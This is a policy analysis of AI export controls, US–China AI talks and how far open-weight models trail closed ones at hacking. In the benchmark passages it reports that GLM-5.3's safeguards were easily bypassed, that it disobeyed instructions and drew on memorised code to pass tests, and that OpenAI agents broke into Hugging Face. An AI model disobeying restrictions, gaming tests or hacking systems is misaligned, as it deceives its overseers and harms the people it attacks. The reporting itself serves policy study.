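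The United States has already given up some leverage by allowing H200 sales without asking China's developers for restraint in return. But the H200 may offer little leverage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which suggests he wants to keep the lead rather than trade it.

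### What China proposes to control

China's government is also starting to restrict its own technology, for reasons about as mixed as Washington's. On 16 October 2026, it proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites, apps or other online services. DeepSeek could therefore keep answering a German customer's requests from servers in China, but it might need permission to install a restricted model in a Frankfurt data centre.

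The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, a nonproliferation aim, and gave the example of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The controls don't cover API access, which is compatible with that aim up to a point, because a Chinese developer could still refuse an extortionist's request or close his account. Leaving out API access fits a commercial aim at least as well, because Chinese companies could keep selling AI abroad while keeping the technology behind it at home.

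The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so nobody would need a Chinese licence to copy a model whose weights are already online. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. Together, these provisions suggest that a developer might have to apply for a licence before publishing a new open-weight model with restricted technology. Chinese open-weight models will keep spreading if officials approve nearly every application. Refusing licences for the models best at writing malicious software would do a good deal for nonproliferation, whatever the officials' motives.

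The consultation closed on 15 November, and officials may still change the proposal. In July they discussed stricter measures with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Those measures might have restricted foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

| Activity | China's October 2026 proposal | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a model through an API | Excluded | The June 2026 order required a licence for two Anthropic models for 18 days |
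| A company installs a model on servers abroad | Controlled if the model contains restricted technology | The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the largest unpublished models, but BIS abolished it in November 2026 |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | Simplified licensing for open-source exports; no control on what is already public | The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights |
| A company runs AI chips in another country | Simplified licensing for Chinese companies' own computing centres | Licence required to supply advanced chips to centres that serve Chinese companies above a limit |

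Because it leaves API access alone, the Chinese proposal is closer than the June order to the traditional idea of an export.

American and Chinese policies also conflict over data centres. China would make it easier for its companies to run data centres abroad, from which they could sell AI over the internet without releasing the weights. The American rule from November makes it harder for them to equip those centres with American chips. An American official who worried only about criminals using open-weight models might prefer China's approach.

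### What the US–China dialogue has produced

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry statement in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

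At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the brief Chinese version. The American text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is nearly the same, but it calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November instead of in November. Neither text defines an incident or names the officials who would respond to one.

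The Shenzhen meeting added two spoken commitments. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this commitment. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

Bessent had hoped for something more practical, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any result from it.

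Criminals and terrorists have come up in the talks but have no clear place on the agenda. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. The announcements that followed mention only "risks and benefits".

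*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three subjects for the November session: how to classify and grade AI risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to give other countries a voice. None of these is specifically about non-state actors, though a scheme for grading risks could include how much a model would help them.

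Experts who spoke to VOA mostly expected the incident channel to deal with accidents, such as an AI agent that breaks into a website in the other country. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also included deliberate attacks that use AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. A working channel could stop Beijing from mistaking an American company's accident for an American attack, but it would not prevent a criminal group from obtaining the model.

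In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system, a topic much closer to nonproliferation. Both countries could require the same tests of whether a model can help with malicious software or pathogens before anyone publishes its weights. A Chinese company that had to hold back a model would then have less reason to fear that an American competitor would publish a similar one. Neither government would have to sell the other chips or reveal its military systems, but each would have to trust the other's testers or find a way to check their work.

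The dispute over chips could still end the talks. On 1 December China's commerce ministry listed the limits on remote computing among American measures that it said departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*. McGuire thinks the relationship may not be able to support much more than September's modest results. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their disagreements over AI chips unresolved.

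## Does either kind of restriction work, and at what cost?

Nonproliferation succeeds if only a few actors hold a dangerous capability until everyone else has had time to prepare for it. Denial succeeds if the rival stays behind for as long as the restriction lasts. By both standards, the results up to late 2026 are mixed. Models that anyone could download took roughly four to seven months to match the hacking skill of the best closed ones, which gave defenders a head start that was probably too short. Chinese developers were still behind American ones and appeared to train on much less computing power, but it is hard to tell how much of their lag the export controls caused.

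The same delay can be too short for nonproliferation and still useful for denial. Five months gives a hospital little time to replace old software, but a rival's army that is always five months behind will be behind when a crisis starts.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a similar method with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when no model of any kind was significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

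"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

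Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. But to keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often have outside companies host the Chinese models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

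Hacking ability matters more here than general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI is less sure of the network result because it has fewer such tests. AISI also did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results may slightly underestimate them.

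The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar conclusions. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. CAISI judged GLM-5.3, the successor released in August, to be about four months behind the American frontier in hacking (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

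| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
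| CAISI, cited by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag may be closer than they seem. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with those models, while a lag of six or seven months puts it level with the best models of February. So a small difference in how testers score GLM-5.3 could change the lag by two months or more.

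It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking has shrunk. On general ability, Epoch AI's estimate rose slightly, from three months for the period between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

In July 2026, the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 several tests, including ExploitBench. This test uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns partial credit for steps such as making the browser crash. The last step is to run the attacker's own code, which lets the attacker take over the target.

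Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 had scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was wider on the last step. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached it in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. In the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5.

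Kimi K3 completed that attack in one of ten attempts, a result that is harder to interpret. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, an attacker who tries twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. In a real company, though, some of the failed attempts would probably set off alarms. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

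UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

Open-weight models nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at the hardest part of the work within weeks of July, when an official reading the assessment could have concluded that they were far behind. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kumari reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anyone could now download GLM-5.3, about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos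 Preview.

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best models of April but not with those of July. It succeeded in 50 attempts, or 12 per cent, while the closed models in the British and American assessment completed about 49 per cent of the tasks. The testers may have set up the benchmark differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular also found a large gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical test.

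Some tests may exaggerate what both open and closed models can do. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model had drawn on its memory of the original code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the correct version can spot a change without identifying why it is dangerous, but this would help much less with a bank's private software. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the finding casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap between open and closed models.

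### Was the head start long enough?

Anthropic regards its limited release of Mythos Preview as a success. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the release gave trusted defenders a head start before malicious actors had a comparable model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and wants its access rules to look justified. But CAISI and Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking that they had seen, so Anthropic is probably right that the restriction anticipated a real danger.

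Attackers had to wait only partly because Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through its API in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI lists both among the biggest jumps it has measured. Some of the delay therefore depended on OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. Keeping the weights private mattered for both companies, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

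In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. By Anthropic's own measurements, Z.ai released one, GLM-5.3, in under three months. The prediction may still prove right because it was about many companies, but a defender who had planned on having at least six months would have been unprepared.

Patching can take longer than a head start lasts. Suppose that finding a flaw takes one month, writing and testing a patch takes two, and getting hospitals to install it takes three. That is six months in total, so a five-month head start would leave the hospitals exposed for one month.

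Fixing a software flaw can also reveal it to attackers. The developers of the Firefox browser work in public, so the code for a security fix can appear before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises work in which its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this does not need to discover any flaws. The obvious remedy is for software makers to publish the code for fixes later and deliver updates faster, which they can do whether or not access to AI models is restricted.

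All this supports Helen Toner's view that restrictions are a way to gain time to adapt. The delay for hacking lasted only months and ended when one company published its weights. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a criminal could run something like Mythos Preview at home by the spring of 2027, without placing a large chip order that someone might notice.

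### When defences take longer than the delay

Toner's approach works best where defenders can act within the time they gain, which they may not be able to do against an engineered disease. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Britain authorised its first vaccine that December, after one of the fastest development efforts in history, and most of the world waited longer. If AI helped someone create a new pathogen, defenders might not know what to vaccinate against until people were ill.

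Governments can prepare more generally, for instance by improving ventilation and stockpiling masks, which work against many airborne diseases. These measures take years. If improving ventilation in a country's schools and hospitals took five years, a five-month delay would cover only a twelfth of that time. The delay would help, but the country would need to start the work long before a dangerous model appeared.

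An attacker making a pathogen also faces obstacles that a hacker does not, because the work requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill that a model's advice cannot fully replace. Governments already control some of those materials, and can do so without controlling the model. These obstacles make the spread of such a model less immediately dangerous than it sounds, but the objection to relying on adaptation remains, because there may be no time to correct the mistake if the obstacles are weaker than people hope.

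The argument for a long restriction is stronger for biology than for hacking, but nobody has shown that one is feasible. Nobody knows whether open-weight models will catch up in biology as quickly as in hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Developers could slow the process by leaving dangerous biological data out of training, but all of them would have to do so, including those that publish weights. Such companies have so far offered little; Z.ai's delay was two weeks. The White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

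### Have chip controls held China back?

Open-weight models are also a rough guide to how far China is behind the United States, because China's best models have mostly been open. In April 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly above the 149.1 scored by Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was available only through an API. This guide is less reliable for earlier years, when American companies also published leading open-weight models. It also leaves out anything that Chinese companies or the Chinese army keep secret.

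Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, though not by a long time. It is harder to tell whether the chip controls caused this gap, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to American chips. The most useful evidence is how much computing power each model took to train. Epoch AI publishes estimates, though it labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The last column of this table converts them into the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to finish the training run in 90 days, assuming each chip ran at 40 per cent of its maximum speed.

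| Model | Released | Estimated operations in training | Index score | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 | 6,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | 1,100 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 162,000 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 21,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | 1,400 |
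| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | 1,900 |

People who think the controls work can point to how little the Chinese training runs grew. Estimated training compute rose by a factor of only 1.8 in the thirteen months between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, and Kimi K2.5 still used less than a tenth as much as GPT-5. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used more, an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but that is still less than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Moonshot's use of Nvidia servers in Thailand also suggests that it could not get the hardware it wanted at home.

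However, Chinese companies may have kept their training runs small partly by choice. OpenAI faced no export controls, yet it used 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, about as many as the Chinese developers used. A company that expects customers to run a model on their own hardware has good reason to keep it small.

People who think the controls have failed, or have spurred China on, can point to the scores. Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computing power, if the speculative figure is right. The Chinese models' score rose 15 points in those thirteen months with barely more computing power. On this view, a shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to use computing power efficiently, and they will keep that skill when they have enough chips of their own.

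Developers everywhere have become more efficient, so Chinese developers' efficiency alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it. A fairer comparison is between American and Chinese models of similar size and date. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, took about the same computing power as gpt-oss-120b, from August, and scored 145.8 against 140.8. That is some evidence of greater Chinese efficiency, but the margins of error overlap, and the difference could also come from tuning to public tests or copying American models.

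The controls have probably kept Chinese training runs smaller than they would otherwise have been, but they have not produced a multi-year lead in model capabilities. However, the index scores a single model's ability, so it doesn't measure the advantage of having enough chips to run more copies.

### How few smuggled chips would matter

It is hard to know how many restricted chips reach China because smugglers don't declare them. A jump in a country's chip imports could reflect smuggling or legitimate demand. But it is possible to work out how many chips would make a difference.

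About 1,900 H100s would be enough to train Kimi K2.5 in three months, while the largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer would actually need several times more than 1,900, because developers also run experiments, abandon failed attempts and serve customers. Even so, a smuggling network could supply one such project with relatively few chips. Repeating Grok 4's training run in the same time would take about 162,000 chips, which someone would have to smuggle, house and power without attracting attention.

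A few thousand diverted chips would therefore hardly change the balance between two great powers, but they could be enough for a company to train and publish a model that criminals can use.

The November 2026 limit on rented chips has the same problem. At the same assumed speed, the 757 H100s that a Chinese company can still rent from one foreign data centre could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in a little over seven months. The limit would delay such a model by about four months compared with a 90-day run, unless the company used several data centres for different projects. A model on the scale of GPT-5 would take about seven years to train on the same chips, so the limit would effectively ban it.

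### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese developers could also narrow the gap by distillation, which chip controls and secured weights do not prevent. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If it is true, Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and released GLM-5.2 less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5 came out.

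Distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the last step of ExploitBench, a possibility The Decoder raises in its headline. American companies block many requests for working exploits, so a developer training on their models' answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but few examples of the hardest attacks. If so, safeguards meant to stop criminals would also slow down a rival.

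GLM-5.3 complicates this explanation. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so Z.ai could not openly buy access, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have copied other models, found its own methods or obtained access in secret. In any of these cases, restricting Mythos Preview did not prevent a near-equal model from appearing in about five months.

Companies can look for distillation by watching for customers who send huge numbers of systematic questions. To do this they need to know who their customers are, and that is easier to learn from identity and ownership checks than from a classifier that reads one request at a time. Developers can attempt this part of denial without cutting off allied users, but a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts.

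### The cost to allies and defenders

The known costs of the June 2026 order include interruptions to British hospitals and to AISI's testing. A government that restricts a model for safety has reason to let allied testers keep using it, because they may find the next problem.

Claims of longer-term harm to American influence are mostly predictions, such as Mark Jamison's about customers lost to competitors. Sakana's advertisement shows that the Japanese company saw an opportunity, but not how many customers moved. Finding out whether the order drove them away would require comparing sales before and after June and accounting for other changes.

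Price is the hardest of these other changes to separate out. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, and the cheaper models came out months later, but a German manufacturer could switch for the lower price alone.

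The June order gave such a buyer another reason, because nobody in Washington can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Hamburg. After seeing Fable 5 disappear in an evening, a careful manager might keep an open-weight model in reserve even if it was somewhat worse. If many do, the United States loses revenue and influence to the rival it was trying to hold back.

Relying on a Chinese open-weight model also carries risks for defenders. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. According to Help Net Security, Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

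Defenders have still used such models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The June order had ended by then, so it did not force this choice. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, thinks that is overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos is more convincing where defences are slow to install. Delangue's point is stronger for a company like his own, whose engineers can start using a new tool during an attack.

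Restrictions can temporarily leave defenders without access worse off than attackers. From late August 2026 anyone could download the Chinese model GLM-5.3, but Anthropic did not let individual security professionals apply for a Mythos model until October. Until then, a skilled researcher outside Project Glasswing could get patches and descriptions of flaws from Anthropic's limited service, but had to use a Chinese model or qualify for OpenAI's programme to write and test an exploit. Anthropic's access rule made sense when nobody else had the capability, but it handicapped honest users once somebody published a model that did. Anthropic reduced the problem by widening access in October, at least a month late.

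Some allied governments may prefer to build their own models. The computing cost is modest for a model that trails the leading ones. Assuming each H100 rents for $2 an hour, the final training run would have cost about $8 million for Kimi K2.5 and about $700 million for Grok 4. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a great deal to both. A middle-sized country could probably afford a model like Kimi K2.5, but anyone can already download a similar one for free.

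A country might still want its own model for its hospitals or its army, because it would know how its engineers had trained the model and no foreign government could withdraw it. Such a model would not replace access to the best American systems for finding flaws. The country would also need chips, and the best ones are American designs subject to US export controls, so it would still depend on Washington for its next model.
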